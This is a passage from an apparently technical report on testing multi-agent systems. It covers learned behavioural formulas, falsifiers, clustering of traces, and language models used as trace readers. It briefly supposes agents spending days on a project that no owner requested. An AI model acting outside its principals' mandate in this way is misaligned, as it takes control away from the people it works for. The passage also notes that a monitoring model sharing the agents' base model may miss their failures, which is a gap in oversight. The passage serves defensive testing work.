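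The program is biased toward formulas that are often true and describe a fairly constant number of agents. It measures constancy by the average change in that number from one time step to the next. If 40, 41, 40, 41 and 40 agents are answering customers, the average change is 1. If 0, 0, 45, 0 and 0 agents are selling everything they own, it is 22.5. The program would therefore tend to learn formulas for routine behavior and miss those for a brief panic, so it is poorly suited to describing rare failures directly.

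That preference is useful if the tester wants a description of normal behaviour. For example, the program could learn from healthy runs that at least 30 agents are always answering customers, and a falsifier could then look for disturbances that break this rule. As in Miller's search, a violation is only a departure from the norm, and some departures will be improvements. The learned formula still has an advantage over a measure of distance from a normal run, because a person can read it and reject it if it describes something unimportant.

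The formula may also classify faults in the recordings as normal, for example if the agents were already starving or excluding certain customers. Xu and Julius note that their method can't produce a formula outside its four templates, so the tester's choices still limit what it can learn.

### Reading unusual traces

The remaining option is to look at the runs. Chérel and colleagues examined nine of their 4,555 patterns. At ten minutes each, reading one trace for every pattern would take a person roughly 19 working weeks. The method in the robot swarm study reduces this work by grouping similar behaviours before returning them to the user. A tester could read one typical trace from each group, then more from any group that looks suspicious.

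Language models can read far more traces than people can, including the agents' messages, which numerical measures mostly leave out. A model might flag that two agents have been talking for days about a project that no owner requested. But if the model reading the traces is the same one the agents are built on, it may share their mistakes, as in Reid and colleagues' example of the five fraud detectors. A tester can check the model by mixing in traces with known failures and counting how many it flags. This tests only for failures that the tester already knows, so people should still read some of the traces that the model passed as normal.

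The choice of traces matters as much as the choice of reader. An archive of unusual patterns contains runs that differ on the chosen measures, so it may miss a failure that changes none of those measures. Some of the traces should come from a random sample of all runs, including those that look ordinary. If a reader finds a failure in that sample, the tester can write a formula for it and use a falsifier to look for the smallest disturbance that causes it.
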